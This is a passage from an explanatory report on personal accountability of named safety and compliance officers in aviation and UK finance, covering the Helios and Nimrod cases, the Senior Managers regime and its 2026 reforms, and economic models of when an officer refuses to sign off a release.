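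The Supreme Court of Cyprus had meanwhile ordered a retrial, with six of its nine judges in favour, according to the Associated Press' *Cyprus court orders retrial regarding plane crash*. The attorney-general then abandoned the retrial because three of the four men already had Greek convictions, and nobody can stand trial twice for the same offence. A defence lawyer said in Fox News' *Lawyer Cyprus drops charges against defendants in Helios air crash trial* that prosecuting the fourth alone would have been difficult.

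Nobody in either country was charged with failing as accountable manager. The cases against the airline's managers were about the pilots' fitness, although the accountable manager had been warned about much more, including the quality system, training records and working hours. Prosecutors may have focused on the pilots' fitness because it was closer to the cause of the crash. If an accountable manager neglects a quality system for two years, prosecutors still have to persuade a court that a better one would have prevented the crash.

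### Just culture

Airlines rely on staff to report their own mistakes, and staff who expect punishment will keep quiet. The aviation industry has therefore adopted "just culture", which EU Regulation 376/2014 defines as a culture in which people are not punished for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

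Under the Regulation, pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others must report specified occurrences within 72 hours. Employers may not penalise staff for what a report contains, whether they wrote it or are mentioned in it. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional care. Member States must also not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learn of only through these reports.

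That last protection applies "without prejudice to" national criminal law, so a prosecutor can still act after a fatal crash. Under the Regulation, aviation and judicial authorities should agree in advance how to balance the needs of justice against the supply of safety information. But an engineer deciding whether to admit an error cannot be sure how a court will see it. For example, an Athens court convicted Irwin, who had checked the Helios aircraft before its last flight, over a pressurisation control that he had not reset. The appeal court cleared him the following year.

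Prosecutors also argue, reasonably, that if reporting an error gave immunity from prosecution, reckless employees could protect themselves by filing a report, and bereaved families would have no recourse. Just culture tries to separate honest mistakes from recklessness, but someone has to judge which is which, usually after a disaster and under public pressure.

Safety reports are the accountable manager's best information about the airline, but each one is also evidence of what the manager could have known. A manager worried only about prosecution might therefore prefer fewer reports. Mandatory reporting limits that temptation because the airline must pass reports to the authority and follow them up.

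### The Nimrod Review and military duty holders

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. His *Nimrod Review*, published in October 2009, concluded that the accident was preventable.

Much of his criticism concerned the aircraft's safety case, the document meant to show that it was acceptably safe to fly. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence, with the technology company QinetiQ as adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the work had missed a serious fire hazard, and that the Ministry's project team had delegated management of the safety case to a relatively junior person without adequate oversight. He criticised ten people by name, from all three organisations. No court had tried them,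 but being named in such a report is itself a heavy penalty.

He also blamed the system around them. Years of reorganisation and cost-cutting had distracted the Ministry from airworthiness, and responsibility for it had become so widely spread that it was hard to tell who held it. He recommended an independent regulator and a clear chain of identifiable duty holders. The Military Aviation Authority began work in 2010, and its rules now name duty holders at three levels: the head of the service, a senior commander below them, and the commander who runs the flying at a base or for a particular fleet.

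Each duty holder is personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying under their command, and must keep it tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If they cannot, they must refer it to the next level up or stop the flying. A civil airline has one person at the top and expects problems to reach them, whereas the military system assigns larger risks to more senior people. Because a different part of the Ministry buys and supports the aircraft, a commander can ground a fleet but may be unable to pay for its repair. The Qualified Person faces the same difficulty.

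### The accountable manager and the five questions

1. What must the person do? They must run a system continuously, so a failure is likely to be something they left undone, such as a post that stayed vacant all summer. The minutes of the safety review board may be the best record of what they knew and decided.

2. What can they stop or fund? They can do both, which makes this the strongest position of any named officer so far. The limit comes from above, since an accountable manager who is not the owner has only the money that the owner provides.

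3. What are they able to know? They depend on the safety manager and the compliance monitoring manager, but the rules require compliance findings to reach them. Outside auditors add a source that the airline doesn't control. After three warnings, the accountable manager at Helios could hardly have claimed to lack information.

4. What protects them when they refuse? ORO.GEN.200 and ORO.GEN.210 contain no protection against dismissal. An owner who wants a more compliant accountable manager must at least obtain the regulator's approval for the change, which gives the regulator a chance to ask why. The safety manager has less protection, because the regulator only needs notice of a replacement. Regulation 376/2014 should protect a safety manager who files a report, but would be less help to one whose employer has simply tired of hearing objections.

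5. What must an accuser prove? For the British offence, the prosecutor must prove the breach, and the accused can escape by proving that reasonable care could not have avoided it. This is close to strict liability with a defence of due care. For manslaughter, the prosecutor must also connect the accused's own negligence to the deaths. The Cypriot judges thought that two executives were too far from the hiring of pilots to be responsible for it. An accountable manager could use the same argument in many cases, because they are supposed to delegate that kind of work.

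## How does the UK decide that a senior manager in finance is at fault?

An airline has one accountable manager, but a large bank runs many different businesses, and one person could not credibly oversee them all. British law therefore divides responsibility among the senior managers who head each part, and sets out a test for deciding when one of them is at fault. Parliament wrote that test after the 2008 financial crisis, when taxpayers rescued several banks and regulators penalised almost none of the people who had run them.

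### Why the older rules failed

Peter Cummings ran corporate lending at HBOS, one of the banks that needed rescuing. In 2012 the Financial Services Authority, the regulator at the time, fined him £500,000 and banned him from the industry. It did not penalise anyone else at the bank, including the chief executives he had reported to.

Under the older Approved Persons Regime, the regulator could already act against an approved person who broke the principles of conduct that applied to them, according to CMS Law-Now's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015). But it had to show what that person had done wrong, in banks where committees made the decisions and subordinates carried them out. The FCA later acknowledged that individuals had claimed ignorance or hidden behind collective decisions, and that there was often little realistic prospect of enforcement against senior people. Mondaq's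 *Personal responsibility of directors and senior managers of banks* says regulators had put such cases in the "too difficult" box.

In July 2012 Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, after bank staff were caught manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate used in loans worldwide. Its final report came out in June 2013. The commission's chairman, Andrew Tyrie MP, said that senior figures had sheltered behind an "accountability firewall" (UK Parliament, *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good*, 2013). He blamed regulators and governments as well as bankers.

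The Commission wanted each bank to assign its most important responsibilities to specific senior people, who would remain responsible even if they delegated the work or made decisions as a group. The Bank of England adopted the Commission's principle that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". The Bank accepted that large organisations must delegate, but said this must not dilute the responsibility of those at the top.

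Parliament put most of this into the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. The new regime started for banks on 7 March 2016. The government extended it to insurers in December 2018 and to most other financial firms a year later.

### Approval, statements and maps

A regulator must approve a candidate before a bank can appoint them to a designated senior role, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. The bank must first check that the candidate is "fit and proper", meaning honest, competent and financially sound, and the regulator then makes its own assessment. LexisNexis' *Section 56 Prohibition orders* sets out that lack of fitness is also the ground for a ban, so senior managers must keep meeting the standard after they are appointed.

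The regulator has three months to decide an application. According to figures the FCA gave in April 2026, it had decided 99.7% of recent applications within that time, and the PRA had decided all of its own. These figures don't show how many candidates the regulators rejected, or how many firms withdrew an application because they expected a refusal.

With each application, the firm submits the candidate's Statement of Responsibilities. The regulators also have a list of prescribed responsibilities, such as the firm's defences against financial crime, and the firm must assign each one to a senior manager. The management responsibilities map shows how the whole firm is organised, including who reports to whom and what the committees do. If something goes wrong, the regulator can start from the map to find the senior manager responsible for that area.

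Staff below this level do not need a regulator's approval, but if their jobs could cause significant harm, the firm must check and certify every year that they are fit and proper. This Certification Regime covers around 139,000 people, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026).

Conduct rules apply to nearly everyone in the firm apart from support staff such as cleaners. They require people to act with integrity, to use due skill, care and diligence, and to be open with the regulators. Senior managers have four more rules. They must take reasonable steps to ensure their part of the business is under effective control and complies with the rules, they must delegate only to suitable people and then oversee them, and they must tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about. A senior manager who doesn't report such a problem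 breaches the last rule, even if the problem was somebody else's fault.

### The test in section 66B

Section 66B of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 defines misconduct for the PRA, and section 66A does the same for the FCA in almost identical words. A person is guilty of misconduct if they meet any of three conditions. Condition A is a breach of the conduct rules. Condition B is being knowingly concerned in the firm's breach of a regulatory requirement. Condition C, usually called the duty of responsibility, applies only to senior managers and requires the regulator to establish four elements.

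Suppose a bank moves its current accounts to new software. For five months the software fails to report large cash deposits to the team that looks for money laundering, and nobody notices. A new head of retail banking takes over in the third month.

**(a) The person was a senior manager at the time.** A senior manager is somebody with a regulator's approval for a designated function. The head of retail banking qualifies, but the deputy who chose the software does not, however much of the work they did, and the regulator could act against them only under Condition A or B. This requirement is justified because the approved person accepted the post knowing about the duty. But a firm could try to keep a powerful person outside the regime by giving them a modest title, which is one reason why regulators read the responsibilities maps.

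**(b) The firm broke a relevant requirement, or continued to break one, while the person was a senior manager.** Relevant requirements are mainly those made by or under the Act. A bank that loses heavily on loans has not necessarily broken any, so a senior manager is not liable under Condition C just for poor commercial judgement. In the example, the bank broke its duty to have effective controls against financial crime. The head of retail banking did not cause this breach, but the condition includes continuing breaches, so it covers a successor who inherits one and lets it continue.

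**(c) The person was responsible for managing any of the activities in which the breach occurred.** The Statement of Responsibilities is the obvious evidence. Under its guidance on the duty, the FCA also considers how the firm divided the work in practice, since a document may be out of date or present someone's role too favourably. Because the test covers "any" of the activities, several people can meet it at once. The head of retail banking, the chief operations officer and the manager in charge of financial crime might all be responsible for part of the activity, and one person's responsibility does not remove another's.

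**(d) The person did not take the steps that somebody in their position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid or stop the breach.** The regulator has to identify something the manager should have done, as well as showing that the firm broke a rule and that the manager was in charge. Under the FCA's guidance, relevant factors include what the manager knew or should have known, how long they had been in the post, and whether they delegated to a suitable person and then checked the work.

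The head of retail banking had been in the job for three months. A reasonable newcomer would probably ask the previous manager for a list of known problems and ask who had tested the new software. She has a good defence if she did that and the technical staff showed her a clean test report that later turned out to be wrong, but a much weaker one if she never asked. The test is whether she took reasonable steps, even if they didn't work.

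The test also seems to protect a manager who lacks the budget to fix a problem. If the head of retail banking asked for a repair and the chief executive refused to fund it, "a person in her position" would also lack that budget. She would still have to show persistence, for example by taking the matter to the board or telling the regulator. The chief executive would then find it much harder to argue that they took reasonable steps. The standard can therefore shift blame up to whoever had the power to act, but only if there is a record of the request.

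The regulator must prove its case on the balance of probabilities. A manager who disputes the decision can take it to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court that considers the evidence afresh.

### The reversed burden that Parliament dropped

Parliament originally passed a harsher version. *Part 4 Conduct of persons working in financial services sector* of the 2013 Act included only the first three elements in Condition C. A senior manager who met them would have been guilty unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. The regulator would have both brought the case and been the first to judge the defence.

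The reversal was the Commission's answer to the accountability firewall. Managers know what they did, but the regulator has to reconstruct it from committee minutes and old emails. The government, the PRA and the FCA all supported the idea, according to Venkata's *A change of heart* (2016). The main legal doubt concerned the presumption of innocence. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) questioned whether the Commission had considered that the reversal might conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights if criminal proceedings ran alongside the regulator's case.

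On 15 October 2015, the government announced in HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* that it would extend the regime to all authorised firms and give senior managers a statutory duty to take reasonable steps. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Extending the senior managers regime to all FSMA authorised persons*, this duty replaced the reversed burden of proof, which would have applied to banks from March 2016.

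Section 25 of the *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016* made the change by replacing the manager's defence with its opposite, element (d). It took effect on 10 May 2016, two months after the regime began. The rest of Condition C came into force no earlier, so no manager ever had to prove their innocence under it.

The two versions apply the same test to the same steps, and differ only when the evidence is thin. Suppose a manager says that she telephoned the software supplier every week, but neither side kept notes. Under the 2013 version, she would probably lose. Now the regulator has to persuade a tribunal that she did not make the calls, or that calls were not enough. Under the standards of fault set out earlier, Parliament moved the duty from strict liability with a defence of due care to a milder standard. The 2013 version would have made cases easier to bring, but it would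 also have made it much easier to punish an innocent manager with bad records. This matters because other people often control a scapegoat's records.

### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The Commission also wanted a criminal offence of reckless misconduct in managing a bank, and the 2013 Act created one. A senior manager commits it if they take, or fail to prevent, a decision that causes the bank to fail. They must have known of the risk of failure, and their conduct must have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected of them. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, a minister told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Debate*, 2016).

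Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone with the offence of recklessly causing a bank to fail. It applies only to decisions made after it came into force in March 2016, so it does not cover the decisions that bankers made before the 2008 crisis. It also requires the bank to fail, which is rare. When the Bank of England sold the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC for £1 in March 2023, the trouble had started with its American parent. Even if a bank failed because of decisions made in Britain, prosecutors would need to prove that one particular decision, out of thousands, caused the failure. A reckless manager does not commit this offence if the bank survives, or if the state rescues it before it meets the legal definition of failure. Because the offence has so many conditions, bankers probably don't think about it often.

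### Jes Staley and the anonymous letter

Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, was the first senior manager the regulators penalised under the new regime. In June 2016 the bank received anonymous letters about a senior employee it had recently hired, whom Staley knew from his previous bank, JPMorgan. The letters also raised questions about what Staley had known of the person's past problems and about his own role in the recruitment.

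Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written them, and compliance staff told him that this was not appropriate. In July he asked again, mistakenly believing that he now had clearance. The security team got help from an American law enforcement agency but did not identify the author. The board learned of the episode early in 2017, and the regulators opened an investigation.

In May 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined him a total of £642,430, after a 30% discount for settling. They found that he had broken the conduct rule on due skill, care and diligence. He was a subject of the complaint and so had a conflict of interest, and he should have left the matter to others. The regulators did not find that he had lacked integrity, and they let him stay in the post. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000 and had to report to the regulators every year on how it handled whistleblowing.

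This case concerned Staley's own conduct, so the regulators needed neither Condition C nor a breach by the bank. It also shows how much a milder finding can matter to the accused. The finding of carelessness cost Staley less than a year's pay, whereas a finding of dishonesty or recklessness would probably have ended his career, as happened later. In 2023 the FCA decided that he had recklessly approved a letter to it that misdescribed his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and banned him from senior roles. In 2025 the Upper Tribunal upheld the ban but reduced his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million.

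Any safety regime depends on people being willing to report problems, and in this case the bank's most senior person tried to identify someone who had reported one. A named officer has the same conflict of interest when a report is about them, which is a reason to keep reports out of that officer's control.

### Carlos Abarca and the supplier's assurance

TSB's failed migration led to a very different case. SABIS, the supplier that built and ran the new platform, belonged to Banco Sabadell, the Spanish group that also owned TSB. TSB's chief information officer therefore had to judge whether a company controlled by his employer's owner was ready, and few people would be comfortable telling a parent company that its technical arm was not.

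In April 2023 the PRA found that Abarca had breached the conduct rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their business complies with regulation. Reviews of SABIS's capacity were missing, and he had little evidence for his assurance to the board. Both omissions came before the failure and were within his responsibilities. The PRA did not have to prove that better evidence would have stopped the migration.

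The board made the final decision to go ahead. Neither regulator announced a penalty against any board member, or against the chief executive, Paul Pester, who left the bank in September 2018.

The reasonable-steps standard helps explain this. A chief executive who asks the responsible expert whether a supplier is ready, and gets a clear yes, has taken a reasonable step. The expert then has to show what evidence supported that answer. Fault therefore tends to fall on the last person who turned uncertain evidence into a firm assurance. A board could still be at fault if it ignored warning signs or set a timetable that discouraged honest advice, but that is harder to prove than a missing piece of evidence. An AI developer's safety officer would be in the same position as the expert, telling the board that a model is ready based on other people's tests.

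### How often regulators punish senior managers

The regulators have published few penalties under the regime. The fines on Staley in 2018 and Abarca in 2023 totalled about £724,000. The number of investigations is harder to establish because the FCA keeps an investigation private until it has a result, except in unusual circumstances. The public rarely hears of investigations that end without action, though these can last years and do real damage to the person investigated.

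Both fines rested on the conduct rules, and both men settled, so no tribunal tested the findings. Neither regulator appears to have published a penalty that relies on Condition C, the provision that Parliament argued over most. Any effect it has had may therefore have come from making managers more careful rather than from penalising them. Testing that would require separate evidence about how managers behave.

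The list may be short because approval keeps unsuitable people out and clear responsibilities make the rest behave, or because the regulators still find senior cases too difficult. The conduct rules offer an easier route to the same person, since the regulator can point to a specific lapse without also having to prove a breach by the firm. The burden of proof may matter less than the regulator's willingness to fight a case against someone who can afford good lawyers.

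### The reforms of 2026

The government now considers the regime too expensive. The FCA estimates that it costs firms £434.5 million a year, according to Katten. The government and both regulators aim to halve its burden and say they will keep individual accountability intact.

In April 2026, the regulators made the changes that they could make on their own. Most took effect on 24 April, as the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) sets out. Firms now have up to six months to report changes to Statements of Responsibilities and responsibilities maps, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). If a document changes several times in that period, they only need to submit the latest version.

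Larger changes need an Act of Parliament. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), which responded to 58 submissions, sets out the government's plan:

- The regulators will be able to let firms fill some senior roles by notifying them of the appointment, without waiting for approval.
- Parliament will repeal the detailed provisions on Statements of Responsibilities, and the regulators will decide in their own rules what to require.
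- The Certification Regime will leave the statute, as will the duties to train staff in the conduct rules and to report breaches of them.

Most respondents agreed. Firms complained that they had to update the statements for trivial reasons, such as temporary cover or a change in reporting lines. A minority worried that without outside approval a firm might appoint unsuitable people under internal pressure, for example from its group's headquarters. Others said the statutory requirements stopped firms from diluting responsibilities.

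On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed how they would use the new freedom. According to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), the roles that would move from approval to notification include the head of internal audit and the chairs of the risk and audit committees, whose job is to check on everyone else. The chief executive, chief finance officer, chief risk officer and chair of the board would still need approval. The head of operations would too, because of the risks from AI and cyber incidents, although the regulators intend to revisit that after two years. Legal 500's *Significant Changes To The Senior Managers And Certification Regime* (2026) reports that the number of roles needing approval at banks and insurers would fall by 40%.

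A notified senior manager would still owe the duty of responsibility, so the test of fault would remain, though the evidence used to apply it might be weaker. Firms would have to keep their statements and maps up to date and hand them over on request, but would no longer routinely send them to the regulator. At present the regulator holds a copy that the firm cannot change after a failure. If the firm holds the only copy, a manager accused under element (c) will depend on a document controlled by an employer that may prefer to see them blamed. A dated archive that nobody can edit would remove most of this risk cheaply.

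The Financial Services and Markets Bill, which contains the statutory changes, entered the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. Its committee stage there ended on 8 July, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Lord Sikka complained that the bill dismantles reforms made after the 2008 crash, including this one (Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*). The bill was still before Parliament in late November. If it becomes law, the regulators expect to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and apply them in the second half, according to Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026). Until then, the existing rules apply in full.

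### The senior manager and the five questions

1. What must the person do? They must run a defined part of the firm with reasonable care and tell the regulators about serious problems. The written definition is the regime's best feature, because a manager can read it before accepting the job and argue about it then.

2. What can they stop or fund? This varies with the role. Section 66B has no equivalent of the aviation rule that the accountable manager must have the authority to finance whatever safety requires. A chief executive can usually find the money, but a head of technology may have to ask for it. The law deals with this only afterwards, when it asks what somebody in that position could reasonably have done.

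3. What are they able to know? They rely on reports from below, as in aviation, and the law expects them to question what they read. Abarca's case sets a fairly demanding standard, since a supplier's word was not enough even though the supplier belonged to the same group.

4. What protects them when they refuse? Section 66B does not prevent a bank from dismissing a senior manager who objects too often. But the bank must tell the regulators when a senior manager leaves, and the manager's own duty of disclosure gives them a lawful reason to go to the regulators first. The protection depends on whether anybody there takes the call seriously.

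5. What must an accuser prove? Under Condition C, the accuser must prove all four elements, including the missing steps. Under the conduct rules, it is enough to prove the manager's own lapse, and a manager who settles gets a discount and spares the regulator from having to prove even that in front of a tribunal. An innocent manager who cannot afford years of legal costs might reasonably accept the discount, so a settled case is weaker evidence of fault than it looks.

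## How could a personal duty help an officer refuse?

The rules for Qualified Persons, accountable managers and senior managers do little to protect the job of an officer who refuses to go along with the company. The personal duty may still help officers refuse, because they can tell their employer that they would be breaking the law if they complied. A chief executive can weigh an officer's opinion that a product is unsafe against the drawbacks of delay and reject it, but has no power to waive the officer's legal duty.

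### Winning an argument by being unable to give way

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) explained why such a limit helps the person under it: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If the seller knows this, she can hold out for more. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

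Other examples in the essay are closer to a safety officer's position. Police officers carried numbered traffic tickets that they could not erase, so writing down the licence number before speaking to the driver made any threat pointless. Yale did not let instructors change a grade once they had recorded it. Rules like these protect people from pressure by removing their power to give in.

This kind of commitment only works if the other side knows about it, so managers need to understand the officer's duty before a dispute begins. It also fails if the other side can pay to have it cancelled, as the seller in Schelling's example could do by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A statutory duty is a stronger commitment than a company's own rules because the company cannot lawfully pay a regulator to cancel the duty, whereas its board can rewrite an internal safety policy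 the night before a launch.

The terms of the duty must also be precise. Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can undo an opponent's commitment by persuading them that it doesn't apply. Nobody can persuade a Qualified Person of this when their tablets contain 93% of the dose and the licence requires at least 95%. But a senior manager who must take "reasonable steps" can expect the company's lawyers to argue that the steps taken so far are reasonable. A flexible standard is fairer to an officer after a failure, but makes it harder for them to refuse beforehand.

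### Why the officer's consent should matter

An officer's refusal has little effect if the company can go ahead without their consent. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) used "gatekeeper liability" to mean liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are typical examples. They may not have planned the fraud or profited much from it, but the client needed their help.

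Huang explains in a University of Chicago dissertation that states use gatekeepers because gatekeepers can often detect wrongdoing earlier and more cheaply than the police. Huang also summarises Kraakman's three conditions for a good gatekeeper: they must be able to stop the misconduct, do so at a lower cost than the state, and already have some incentive to stop it.

A Qualified Person meets the first condition, but an airline's safety manager, who can only advise, does not. Most named officers meet the second, because they already work inside the company and see its records. The third is the hardest for them to meet. An accountancy firm with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one, but a safety officer depends on a single employer for their whole salary.

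### A model of the decision

An officer who signs risks a personal sanction if something goes wrong, while an officer who refuses risks their career. If they consider only their own interests, they refuse when

**q × d × L > R**

where:

- q is the chance that the release causes harm
- d is the chance that this harm leads to a personal sanction
- L is the officer's loss from the sanction, after insurance and indemnity
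- R is the cost to the officer of refusing.

In an invented example, the officer believes that the release has a 1% chance of causing harm, that harm would lead to a personal sanction 30% of the time, and that the sanction would cost them £2 million in fines, legal bills and lost earnings. The expected cost of signing is 1% × 30% × £2 million, or £6,000. If refusing would cost them £500,000, perhaps because the company would dismiss them and no other employer would pay as well, they sign. If legal protection cuts the cost of refusing to £5,000, they refuse.

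| Invented case | Expected cost of signing | Cost of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £6,000 | £500,000 | Signs |
| A sanction always follows harm (d = 100%) | £20,000 | £500,000 | Signs |
| The loss is ten times larger (L = £20 million) | £60,000 | £500,000 | Signs |
| The law protects refusal | £6,000 | £5,000 | Refuses |

If refusing cost £500,000, the officer would refuse only if they thought the chance of harm was above 83%. At £5,000, that threshold would fall to 0.83%.

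Halving R has the same effect in the formula as doubling L, but R can be cut by a much larger factor than L can be raised. A bigger penalty alone would make this officer refuse only if the loss exceeded about £167 million, which is more than almost anyone has. Compensating an officer for a lost job costs far less, so when harm is rare, protecting officers who refuse can matter more than raising the penalty. A bigger penalty can be enough when harm is likely. If the chance of harm were 50%, the expected cost of signing would be £300,000, and doubling the penalty would make the officer refuse.

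The model leaves out conscience. Many officers would refuse because they don't want to hurt anyone, and others would sign without calculating anything. The empirical studies address whether liability changes how real managers behave.

The duty can reduce R as well as add to L. A manager who presses an officer to break the law may be taking a legal risk too, and a dismissal the week after a refusal would look bad in court. But the company can wait six months and call the dismissal a reorganisation, so the officer still needs explicit protection.

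Lawmakers can also punish unsafe conduct before it causes harm, which removes q from the calculation. Schelling noted that a threat may have to target a visible preliminary act, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. Suppose signing without the required test results is a breach, and inspectors check one release in ten and always notice a missing test. The chance of a sanction is then 10% instead of 0.3%. A loss of only £200,000 gives an expected cost of £20,000, more than three times the original figure. This works only for conduct that a rule can specify in advance. An officer could have every required test result and still have good reason to think the product dangerous.

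### A more pliable signer

If the officer won't sign, the company can look for one who will. Suppose that refusing costs £5,000 and that three qualified candidates honestly estimate the chance of harm at 0.5%, 1% and 3%. Their expected costs of signing are £3,000, £6,000 and £18,000, so only the first would sign. A company that wants the release will prefer that candidate, who may be the least cautious of the three or may simply be right, and it can get the signature without asking anyone to lie.

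It is harder to find an officer who will agree after another has refused. If the first officer put their reasons in writing, the successor can hardly claim that they did not know about the problem. Suppose this raises the chance of a sanction after harm from 30% to 90%. The expected cost for the least cautious candidate would rise from £3,000 to £9,000, and they would refuse too. This works only if both the successor and the regulator can see the record of the refusal, which the EU's batch-release rules do not require.

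The regulator can also control who replaces an officer, as aviation authorities do when an airline wants to change its accountable manager. Another approach is to stop the company from choosing who signs. Schelling mentioned that employers assign watchmen and policemen in random pairs, which limits bribery and protects them from threats. A company with several approved officers could draw one by lot for each release, although a small company may have only one person who understands the product.

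### Indemnity and insurance

A company can also weaken the duty, without the regulator's consent, by promising to pay the officer's penalties. Suppose that £1.5 million of the £2 million loss is fines and legal bills, and the company agrees to pay them. The officer would then lose only £500,000, so the expected cost of signing falls to £1,500. The officer would sign even if refusing cost only £5,000.

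*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) defends indemnity when the employee's fine and the company's liability add up to the whole harm. Because the two then bear the full loss between them, they have good reason to weigh the security an indemnity gives the employee against the carelessness it might cause. The condition fails when the harm is larger than the company can pay, because part of the loss then falls on people who had no say in the arrangement.

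The company can pay the officer more in advance to compensate for the risk without weakening the duty. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, a careful employee has a 1% risk of a $100,000 fine, and his expected pay rises by $1,000 to make up for it. He would still lose the $100,000 after an accident, so he still has a reason to be careful.

Paying for an officer's lawyers is easier to justify than paying their fines, because it makes an innocent officer less likely to settle. A law could let the company pay for the defence, require the officer to repay the money if they lose, and forbid the company from reimbursing any fine. Insurance reduces the officer's loss just as an indemnity does, but an insurer has a reason to ask about the company's safety record before setting a price.

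### Harms larger than any penalty

No employee can pay for the harm a disaster causes. Polinsky and Shavell cite the explosion at Union Carbide's Bhopal chemical plant and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, where the harm far exceeded the wealth of any company officer. A supertanker captain could cause hundreds of millions of dollars of damage but own only a tiny fraction of that amount. In the invented example, if the harm would cost £10 billion, the expected harm from the release is £100 million, nearly 17,000 times the officer's expected loss of £6,000.

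Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) argue that prison may be the next best sanction when a person's assets limit the effect of a fine. An indemnity does not remove the threat of prison. Polinsky and Shavell add that if the law punishes only negligence, and courts make no mistakes, the threat can make people careful without anyone going to prison. But the threat also has a limited effect when the harm is rare. If the officer would pay £10 million to avoid a prison term, adding it to the sanction raises the expected cost of signing by £30,000, which is still far below £500,000.

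A penalty much smaller than the harm from a disaster may still be enough to make an officer refuse, if it exceeds what the officer would lose by refusing. When a legislature cannot raise the penalty any further, it can still reduce that loss, for example by making the officer's job secure.

### Officers who block too much

An officer who would be punished for a bad release, but gains nothing from a good one, has a reason to refuse both. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth £50 million and might cause harm worth £1 billion. It is worth going ahead if the chance of harm is below 5%. Suppose also that the officer expects to lose £600,000 personally if the harm occurs. If refusing would cost the officer £500,000, they sign at almost any risk. If it would cost £5,000, they refuse whenever the risk is above 0.83%, and so block every release between 0.83% and 5% that would have done more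 good than harm. The two thresholds would match if refusing cost £30,000. No legislator could calculate this figure in practice, but the example shows that the cost of refusing can be too low as well as too high.

Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, reports Bruce Chapman's argument that making companies pay instead of individuals protects the companies from managers who overcomply to reduce their own risk. Polinsky and Shavell similarly warn that employees who fear a court might wrongly find them negligent may take excessive care or avoid worthwhile work altogether.

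A clear standard of fault is the best remedy for excessive caution. If the law punishes only officers who neglected something they should have done, an officer who has met every duty faces little risk from signing, even if harm follows. Under absolute liability, that officer's only protection is to refuse. A bonus for successful releases would also make an officer less cautious, but it would encourage them to sign bad releases as well as good ones.

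The company also needs some way to challenge an officer who refuses everything. But if the chief executive can overrule the officer, the company can also override a justified refusal. Appealing to the regulator instead would reduce that danger, provided the regulator has staff who can judge the product.

### The case for leaving liability with the company

Making the company pay for all the harm it causes might be enough, without naming an officer. Polinsky and Shavell explain that such a company will want its staff to be careful, and will design their pay and discipline to encourage care. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, add that a company can sometimes punish its staff more cheaply or accurately than the state can. It can also change how it does the work. Polinsky and Shavell prove that if the state can take no more from an employee than the employer can,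 fining the employee is no better than making the company pay.

In the refusal model, company liability reduces R, because a chief executive who expects to pay in full for any harm should welcome an officer who stops a dangerous product.

Polinsky and Shavell nevertheless conclude that public penalties on employees can be worthwhile, because a company has limited power over its staff. In their main example, an accident would cost $500,000. The chance of an accident is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if he is careful, and care costs him $2,000 in effort. Care is worthwhile because it cuts the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000.

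The employee will take the job only if he can expect $30,000 after the cost of his effort, and the most the company can do after an accident is to withhold his pay. For him to accept the job and work carefully, it would have to promise him at least $32,323 for a year without an accident. But under that contract he could expect $31,030 if he were careless, which is more than the $30,000 he would keep by being careful. If the state can also fine him $100,000 after an accident, the company must raise his pay to $33,333. He can then expect only $28,000 if he is careless, so he chooses to be careful. The company also gains, because its expected cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would then reduce the company's liability by the amount of the fine, so that the price of its product doesn't reflect more than the actual harm.

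The employee in this example is careless against the company's wishes, whereas a safety officer under pressure works for a company that wants them to sign. Company liability should prevent that pressure, but it doesn't if the company would go bankrupt before paying in full, if nobody is likely to trace the harm back to the company, or if managers collect their bonuses years before the damage appears. A personal duty is most useful in these situations.

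Even a company with good intentions may find it hard to keep a promise to support its officers. Arlen and Kraakman point out that staff may doubt a company's promise to investigate and report wrongdoing, because keeping it will be costly. A promise never to overrule a safety officer has the same weakness. Schelling observed that the legal "right" to be sued helps a company because others can then trust its promises. A company that wants customers to trust its safety decisions might similarly welcome a law barring it from releasing a product without the officer's consent.

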